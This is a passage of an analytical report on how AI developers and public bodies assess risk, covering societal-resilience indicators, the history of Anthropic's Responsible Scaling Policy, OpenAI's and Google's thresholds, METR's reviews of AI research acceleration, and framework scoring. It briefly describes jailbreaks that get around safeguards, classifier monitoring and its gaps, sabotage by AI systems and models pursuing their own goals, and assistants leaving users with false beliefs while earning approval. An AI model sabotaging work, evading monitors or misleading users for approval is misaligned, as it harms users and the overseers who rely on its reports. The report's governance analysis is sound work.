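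Kasirzadeh answers the charge that the accumulative model is too complex to use by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it directs attention to the connections that somebody should monitor. She proposes a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share data, much as financial regulators do. This is a good argument for starting to monitor, but it doesn't give those bodies a number to act on. The comparison with climate change is less helpful here, because scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million and governments have agreed on temperature goals, but there is no equivalent unit for a society's resilience.

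Several groups have since proposed indicators, which vary widely in precision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of effective human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). It presents the scale as conceptual shorthand and does not specify how influence is distributed among people. Two assessors could score the same country 0.4 and 0.7 and have no way to resolve the disagreement.

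*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit et al., suggests more concrete measures. For the economy, it proposes tracking labour's share of income, AI's share, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. For culture, it proposes tracking how much popular content people create, and for politics, the complexity of legislation. Statistical offices already publish labour's share, but the paper does not say whether a fall from 60% to 50% should cause alarm, and such a fall could have causes other than AI. Counting corporate decisions would require access to companies and a rule for when AI has "mainly" made a decision. Legislation was hard to read long before AI, so its complexity alone would not be evidence of AI's influence.

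Gandhi and colleagues offer indicators of how well a country could cope with an attack. Their framework covers the country's vulnerability, its ability to respond immediately and its longer-term preparations, using measures such as medical stockpiles and how quickly organisations install security updates. They tried it on Australia with public data and found specific weaknesses, including in stockpiling for health emergencies. But they had no baseline for adequate resilience, so they could not determine whether Australia had enough. They developed indicators only for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks, so the framework follows harms on the narrow list further along the causal chain but does not yet cover discrimination or lost jobs.

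A 2026 extension, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, applies the approach to companies and AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). Its indicators include whether a company can tie an agent to a verified identity and whether it defines several tiers of risk below its absolute limits. An auditor could check these more easily than the state of a whole society. But they are evidence only of precautions, and a society could become more fragile even if every company met them.

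Another approach is to estimate the harm itself. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace paths from features of an AI system to harm in society, then place the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their assumptions. This could help a regulator decide which societal risks to examine first. It would not have caught the problem in the ten-model example, because a band whose highest value is ten times its lowest is too wide to show a rise of 4%. Jackson and colleagues excluded job displacement and biased algorithms from their research agenda for now, but noted that some of the methods might apply to these harms too.

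The most specific indicator comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not establish why, and the mix of users giving feedback may have changed.

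Users also gave these conversations higher approval ratings than average. A developer that trained its models to maximise approval might therefore make the problem worse, and could not rely on complaints to detect it.

This indicator comes close to supporting an actionable threshold. Anthropic has the data and controls the model, so it could commit in advance to retraining if the rate of severe cases in a fixed type of sample exceeded one in 1,000. The study reports rates and a trend, but sets no such limit. It also measures the potential for harm within single conversations, while Kulveit's argument concerns influence over whole economies and states. People could use an assistant that never misled them and still lose their jobs and political influence to AI.

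A limit of this kind would apply to each company's assistant separately. Someone who relies on three assistants for personal decisions might be at greater risk than any of the three companies could see. To estimate the combined effect, the companies would have to classify conversations in the same way and give the results to someone who could put them together.

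## The case for dividing the work between laboratories and public bodies

A third position on scope holds that whoever has the data on a risk and the means to reduce it should assess it. No single developer has both the data to measure the combined effects of several companies' assistants and the power to act on them. This position therefore keeps each developer's release decisions tied to a few capability thresholds and leaves the assessment of wider effects to public bodies that can observe and change them.

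Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) gives the practical reason for dividing the work, which is that cloud providers, model developers, application makers and the organisations that use AI each have "different visibility into risk and control over different safeguards".

### Where society can intervene

The theory comes from *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which divides the path to harm into five steps: a developer builds a capability, people gain access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Developers and regulators can act on the first two steps by changing what a model can do or who can use it. Adaptation means acting on the other three without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

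The running example is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. The company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that stolen information is less useful (remedy).

These measures correspond roughly to the terms of N × P × h, the formula for expected harm. Avoidance lowers the number of attempts (N), defence lowers the chance that each succeeds (P), and remedy lowers the harm from each success (h). If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, the expected annual loss is $20 million. If society halves all three terms, the loss falls to $2.5 million, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

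Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on models to become less effective as training gets cheaper. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Some developers will release models without safeguards, and users will remove safeguards from others. Controls also block good uses, since a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

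The paper provides a framework for finding interventions but does not estimate how much harm any of them would prevent. It presents adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Bernardi and his co-authors still want developers to test models before release, and to release them in stages so that society has time to prepare.

### Weapons, fraud and wages

For weapons assistance, the principle mostly supports the narrow frameworks, because the developer has the model first and can withhold it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards at that level include classifiers, access controls and security for the model's weights.

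A developer does not have all the data or control all the remedies. OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information held by governments. Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release, partly because governments have expertise and sensitive data. Governments can also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For models that could replace the rare specialists needed to design a new weapon, Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and give policymakers recommendations for early detection and response.

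Some misuse becomes visible only after release. Suppose a gang uses a model to write fraudulent messages to 50,000 pensioners. The developer can see which user accounts requested the messages and the banks can see who sent money, but neither can see the other's records. The developer can close the accounts, the banks can block the payments and the police can make arrests, so a good assessment depends on them sharing information.

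Existing arrangements cover part of this. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google monitors models after release and tries to learn from incidents in its severe-risk domains. Microsoft proposes mandatory reporting of defined critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. A fraud that took $200 from each of many victims might not qualify as severe or critical under either arrangement.

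The division of work changes if the developer has published the model's weights. People can then run copies on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests or withdraw the model. The developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse is before release, and afterwards most of the work falls to banks, police and other defenders.

Labour-market change is the clearest case for a public body. A developer knows what people ask its model to do, but not what their employers pay them, and it cannot change taxes or benefits. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, combined wage data with records of how people in different occupations use Claude. It compared wages in heavily exposed and less exposed occupations, before and after 2023. Across 321 occupations, it found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the exposed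 group and no detectable effect on employment.

This comparison isolates the effect of AI only if nothing else changed the gap between the two groups after 2023. The decline was concentrated among the lowest earners, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so wage growth returning to normal could explain some of it. But if the result holds, a government that watched only the unemployment rate would have missed the effect. Governments could respond to such an effect with wage subsidies or tax changes.

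### How far the companies go

Google and Anthropic accept a limited version of the division. Google says its other responsibility practices address risks outside its framework, and Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Both companies are dividing work among their own teams, which does not commit any public body to act. Companies also draw the boundary in different places. Google's framework covers harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change beliefs or behaviour in ways that cause large-scale harm, while OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework.

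For catastrophic risks, Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

Microsoft would assign more of the work to governments. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes the company's president, Brad Smith, as saying the technology industry has built a system "no one within it controls or feels fully accountable to address". Microsoft wants the law to require government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also wants governments to have authority, established in advance, to demand more information or safeguards and, if necessary, to restrict access to computing power.

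The other half of Microsoft's plan is societal resilience. Governments and companies would use the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its wider spread to strengthen whatever the new capability could be used to attack. The executive summary covers cybersecurity, biological threats, cryptography, dangerous chemicals and supply chains, but not wages or discrimination. The proposal therefore addresses later steps in the causal chain, but mostly for narrow harms, and leaves open who should assess many of the broad ones.

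Public research bodies have started to cover a wider range of topics. The AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, and its *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* describes joint work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, along with research into how chatbots interact with users in sensitive contexts. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* has a chapter on societal resilience, which includes monitoring the AI ecosystem and responding to incidents. These research programmes and priorities can supply evidence but do not oblige anyone to act on it.

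### Can economic monitoring stop a release?

Anthropic monitors social effects itself. It says its Economic Index tracks how people use Claude across American states and hundreds of occupations, and whether they delegate tasks to it or work with it. Its economists have also modelled the American economy of 2030 in *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. In these scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI roughly doubles the normal rate of growth, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer if growth is faster than any in economic history.

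None of these results triggers a release decision under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The chief executive and a designated officer, who make the final decision on deployment, could take the Index into account but don't have to. The policy does require Anthropic to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Evidence of higher productivity could therefore support a release, but no rule requires Anthropic to count evidence of lower wages against it.

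One kind of workforce data could affect a release indirectly. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Junior technical positions had also become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring. The policy's threshold for automated research is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, so a later study of this kind could be relevant evidence. But the threshold exists because rapid AI progress could threaten international security, so the researchers' job losses would not themselves count as the harm.

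Anthropic's recent decisions fit this reading. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two months earlier its chief executive, Amodei, had listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* cover risk assessment, testing, outside evaluators and the speed of development, but none is specifically about jobs. In December he said that employment risks could affect the pace of American deployment (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*), but that statement is not a promise to hold back a model when the Index reaches a stated level.

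Supporters of dividing the work can defend this arrangement because Anthropic has some of the data on jobs but few of the remedies. Anthropic's *Economics* says the team's purpose is to help policymakers and the public understand and prepare. The Index would become part of an actionable threshold only if a government committed to act when the Index reached a certain level.

### Two objections

The more serious objection is that nobody may deal with a risk assigned to "society". A developer can say that unemployment is the labour ministry's responsibility, while the ministry waits for proof that AI is the cause. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that AI's role in a harm is often indirect and diffuse, and that society took decades to act on smoking even after its dangers were widely known. They also warn that a major disruption to the labour market could cause instability that is harder to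 fix than the first stages of automation would have been. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, adds that AI can advance enormously in the several years Congress may take to act.

One reply to this objection is to specify, before the harm arrives, which public body will respond, what indicator will trigger the response and what the response will be. A law that extended unemployment benefits when unemployment reached 6%, whatever the cause, would do all three. Microsoft's proposal to establish powers in advance applies similar reasoning to dangerous capabilities. But this reply works only where a legislature has passed such a law. Elsewhere, a developer that leaves a risk for society to manage is relying on an institution that may not exist, and should at least report what it knows until some body accepts the task.

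Critics also object that public bodies would depend on the companies they are meant to check. Edlich and Slok could do their analysis because Anthropic chose to publish its data, and a company can stop publishing or change its method. One company's data can also misrepresent overall AI use. If 30,000 of the 100,000 accountants who use Claude switched to a competitor, Anthropic would record a 30% fall in use by accountants, even though just as many accountants were using AI.

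Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could require companies to report aggregate usage statistics. If every large developer used the same categories, a statistical office could add up the figures without reading private conversations. It could also survey employers, which would capture some use of models that people run on their own computers. Neither method would show exactly how AI had affected wages, but the office would no longer depend on one company's willingness to publish data. Voluntary publication has some value in the meantime, since it allowed outsiders to reach a conclusion about wages that was unfavorable to AI.

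### The factual questions

The case for each position depends on the answers to five factual questions:

1. **Do capability thresholds change what developers do?** If companies weaken their thresholds or ignore them when a model gets close, the narrow position fails on its own terms. Dividing the work would fail too, because it leaves release decisions to the same thresholds.
2. **Can anyone set a usable threshold for a social harm?** Manipulation is a good test, since Google and OpenAI reached different decisions about it. A threshold that worked would weaken the argument that developers should leave such harms to others.
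3. **What happens when the law widens the scope?** Developers might respond with measurable limits and new safeguards, as supporters of broad assessment hope. They might also produce longer documents and pay less attention to the most severe risks.
4. **Do broad assessments lead anyone to act?** Dividing the work depends on this as much as broad assessment does, because public bodies would have to act on what they found.
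5. **What do narrow assessments miss?** A serious harm that a developer could have found and prevented before release would favour a broader framework. If only banks, hospitals or statistical offices could have seen it, the case for dividing the work would be stronger.

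## Whether capability thresholds have changed what laboratories do

Narrow assessment is worth the effort only if companies behave differently when a model gets close to a threshold. Anthropic has the longest record to check, because it published the first safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times. Its record and the shorter ones of OpenAI and Google indicate that thresholds led the companies to add safeguards, but that the companies usually could not establish whether a model had reached the threshold, even for biological weapons.

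### What Anthropic promised and what it built

Anthropic based its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a stated capability, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone create a weapon, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the baseline for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could seriously help with weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what such models could do.

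The policy also implied a pause if a model needed safeguards that Anthropic lacked. As late as May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the whole policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it used them. Anthropic (2026) still has them on its policy page. They describe four layers of protection against misuse:

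- Access controls would give trusted users, such as safety testers, different permissions from the public.
- Classifiers would check each request and each answer for dangerous content in real time.
- Slower monitoring would use a cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one.
- A rapid-response team would find and patch jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

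The security plans included requiring several people to authorise access to the model's weights.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model was over the threshold for weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy the following February, it said the ASL-3 requirement had pushed it to develop more accurate classifiers and that the standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost.

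Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy works, but its dated plan makes the claim more credible because it described the safeguards and the condition for using them well before that condition arose. The threshold met three of the four conditions for being actionable: Anthropic had defined it in advance, attached a specific action to it and controlled the model. It did not meet the fourth, measurement, and Anthropic compensated by acting without being sure that the model had crossed the threshold.

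The safeguards had weaknesses. Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security had to withstand. It reasoned that many people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. That reasoning may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that Anthropic later disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed at the time. Safeguards that a company installs because of a threshold therefore still need to be checked.

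### Why biology tests stopped settling the question

Quick tests of biological knowledge were useful while models did badly on them, because a low score was good evidence of low risk. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make that argument.

A high score did not show that the risk was high either. Someone making a weapon also has to obtain materials, handle them without accident and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. A written test can show that a model knows what to do at each step, but not whether a novice who followed its advice would succeed. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and concluded that pre-set capability levels had been "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated.

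A trial in a real laboratory should help, because it measures what people manage to do. Anthropic supported an extensive one, but the results were also ambiguous. Anthropic said the length of such studies was a particular problem, because more powerful models are available by the time a study ends. This delay matters most when the result is reassuring, because a stronger model may give novices substantial help even if the older one gave them little. If the older model did give substantial help, its successor probably would too.

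Small trials can also be inconclusive. If 10 of 100 novices succeed with a model and 5 of 100 succeed without it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the model may have made no difference. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 10%. Recruiting and supervising that many people would take longer, and the model would be further out of date when they finished.

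When Anthropic wrote its policy, it hoped that a model reaching a dangerous threshold would prompt other companies and governments to act too. Anthropic could act on an ambiguous result itself, but it could not use one to persuade others, because its own uncertainty made its public case weak. It also found that US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It had more success in getting others to copy the policy's format. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies have since built their own classifiers for biological weapons.

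### What version 3.0 replaced and kept

A laboratory can adopt safeguards without being sure a model needs them, provided the safeguards are practical. Anthropic expected the safeguards for more capable models to be impractical. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if a model might need such security, possibly on the basis of a test result that nobody could interpret.

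Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the implied commitment to pause development. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone. Security against theft by states moved to the industry recommendations.

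Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It also added a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals for security and safety research, and Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. The policy still calls for delay if Anthropic has a model over its threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

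| Version | Date | Main change to the thresholds or their consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduces the if-then commitments |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; reaching the old one for autonomous replication now prompts only further testing and preparation |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
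| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the list of insiders that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the implied pause and the higher safety levels |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
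| 3.4 | July 2026 | Rewrites the AI research threshold again |

Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, assessed the rewrite for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would largely be judging its own work. On closer study they became more positive. The old commitment had never been unconditional, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest account of these limits to a promise that Anthropic would not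 keep.

They also describe a problem with the old design that applies to any threshold with a severe consequence. If declaring that a model has reached a threshold means stopping work, a company has a strong reason not to declare it. A milder consequence weakens that incentive but also makes the declaration achieve less. In version 3.0, Anthropic accepted a milder consequence to encourage candour, so much of the policy's value depends on whether Anthropic's reports lead anybody to act.

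Anthropic also added sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings to its list of risks. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation, along with references to cyber operations, which it had never treated as a full category. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the core threats in August 2026, even if they might not be catastrophic on their own.

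Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons to follow the feared scenario more closely. In 2025, a model met the threshold if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the May 2026 wording, a model must be able to replace a rare expert. With its help, a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19, without one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. The model's contribution is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

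This wording makes it clearer what assessors should look for, but the experiment is harder to run. Hundreds of novices can attempt a harmless laboratory task, but nobody can responsibly ask dozens of expert teams to develop a new pandemic agent. A harmless substitute would have to resemble such an agent closely enough to be informative. Assessors will probably have to combine partial tests with expert judgement, the same combination that led to ambiguity at the lower threshold.

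### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is the clearest example of how hard a narrow risk can be to measure. The concern is that AI systems could speed up the development of better AI systems so much that nobody has time to respond. One threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to describe the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

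On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling it out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3.0 removed the entry-level threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

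That phrase could refer to progress in what the models can do or to the productivity of the people building them. Version 3.1 settled on the first meaning. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a baseline in which developers use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a combined gain of 9×. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' gain in one, which is 9 × 9, or 81×. Even if doubling researchers' productivity doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 9× in a year but computing power would still grow only 3×, for a total of 27×.

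Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the gap between the two readings. If better algorithms account for the doubling in overall progress, their rate of improvement must have risen two- to threefold. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour has diminishing returns. In her simple model, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four- to ninefold. She puts the current speed-up in labour at about tenfold, because each new improvement takes more work to find. A threshold set at doubled productivity would therefore have been reached much earlier than one set at doubled progress.

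Version 3.4 also addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, but AI tools kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the observed rate would not have changed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the trend might only continue and not accelerate. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

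Assessors therefore have to establish both that progress has doubled and that AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic has also hired more people and bought more computing power, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate, as it is when unemployment rises. Because it has its own records, the company is better placed than a labour ministry to do so, but it still faces the problem despite keeping its list of risks short.

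METR has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice. Its first review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

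Given how uncertain the inputs are, a difference of 0.03 is far too small to separate a model below the threshold from one that has reached it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read the public evidence and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. One argument for a short list of risks was that the public could check the results, but here the public can confirm that a review took place without being able to check most of the evidence behind it.

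Anthropic then declared the threshold met, a decision Zinner traces through the documents the company filed before selling shares to the public. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The report and the 10 November statement are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it expects as well as one that it has observed. Zinner found no announcement of the decision outside the filing.

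Taking expectations into account makes sense when the alternative is to wait for figures that are available only after the research has happened, but it also makes the decision harder to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

The declaration had few immediate consequences. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all its critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, and find jailbreaks better than outside volunteers do. It had launched the security projects by April. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the jailbreak goal in October, after comparing an automated system with its paid contests for outsiders. Such preparation is sensible, but it means that crossing the threshold leads to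 fewer changes.

Outside review is one duty that should become stricter. Anthropic must obtain it for any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. But Anthropic's November decision was about models it expects to build, so the duty may not apply until one of them exists. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models that month. The plan for this threshold does not call for a pause, and since version 3.1 the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks fit, so the pause is weak evidence that the threshold itself changed a decision.

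This threshold meets the four conditions less well than the biological one. Anthropic defined it in advance but redefined it three times in 2026 as its models approached it. Measurements were too imprecise to show whether the models had crossed it. The prescribed actions are specific and within the company's power, but several were already under way.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI first treated a model as having High biological capability in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability as a precaution. These included a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier picks out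 conversations about biology and a second model judges whether the answer would be dangerous.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In August, it paused some internal work on Astra, also because it could not rule out a capability, this time at the Critical level. That pause is the best evidence that a threshold can lead a laboratory to stop work as well as to add a filter to a finished product.

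OpenAI's biological threshold meets the same three conditions as Anthropic's and has the same weakness in measurement. At both companies, the threshold now applies in practice when staff can no longer argue that a model is safe. This rule is reasonable, but it depends on how readily staff give up that argument. A company under commercial pressure could keep judging the evidence of safety sufficient long after a more cautious company would have stopped.

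Google partly addresses this problem by setting alert thresholds below its main thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. It sets the critical levels by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. If a model reaches a critical level, a governance body must approve a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the model's general release. In August 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It applied precautionary safeguards while it continued to assess whether the model had reached the critical level.

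An alert threshold allows for error in a test without making the test more accurate. If a critical level corresponds to a score of 60 and the test can be out by 10 points in either direction, a company that acts at 50 will not miss a model that is really at 60. But it will sometimes add safeguards to a model that is really at 45 and doesn't need them. This precautionary approach gets harder to sustain as the required action becomes more drastic, because unneeded classifiers are a modest burden and an unneeded halt in development would be a large one.

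### How much the frameworks commit companies to

These three companies are among the most forthcoming, so they may give too favourable a picture. In a study for the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks in December 2025. They grouped their 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). A phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher scored each area first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

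Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

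The shortfall differed by area. On governance, combining the companies' best practices would have earned 75%, but the median company scored 20%. Companies could close much of that gap by appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors. On analysing and evaluating risk, even the combined best practices reached only 39%, and every company scored below 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. This fits with what happened to Anthropic's thresholds, since measurement is where companies have the fewest good practices to copy.

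The scores rate written commitments against the standards of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and do not measure how safe the companies are. Anthropic received 34% while its ASL-3 safeguards were in force, and a company whose policy scored higher might have done less in practice. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the scores don't reflect later changes that removed the implied pause and added Risk Reports.

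Stelling and her colleagues also report that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. In July 2025, it released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's limits. xAI then removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August. The draft was not a commitment, and no outside body was in a position to object to the change. xAI may have had other reasons for removing the thresholds, but its behavior is consistent with that of a company that keeps thresholds only while they don't constrain it.

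Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, which reviews frameworks from early 2025 and OpenAI's from 2023. They argue that a test gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, yet none of the frameworks estimated the chance that testers had missed something or the risk remaining after all the safeguards. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, but they wrote the paper for themselves and not the institute.

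For example, suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and its tests miss a dangerous model one time in five. If safe models always pass, about 2% of models that pass are dangerous (0.02 ÷ 0.92). The company could compare that figure with a limit set in advance. Without such an estimate, a passed test looks like proof of safety. Collman and his colleagues accept that both inputs would be guesses at present, but they think a company should publish its guesses so that others can dispute them.

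The companies have since met part of the criticism. When Anthropic and OpenAI applied safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous, they treated their tests as fallible, as the critics had asked. Anthropic's Risk Reports now also give an overall level of risk, though in words such as "low". The critics' point about omitted risks still holds. In 2025, Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the capability well enough, but it also promised to make a compelling case that it had not overlooked any substantial risk. Collman and his colleagues argue that a company can justify leaving out a risk by showing that it is small, but not by saying that it is poorly understood.

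## Whether a usable threshold can be set for manipulation

Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its 2025 commitments, while other companies have added it to or dropped it from the risks they track. OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 and dropped it in April 2025. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework five months later, and OpenAI returned to the subject under that name in May 2026. The two companies build similar models and can read the same research, so their disagreement is a good test of whether a developer can set a usable threshold for a social harm.

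### OpenAI's four levels

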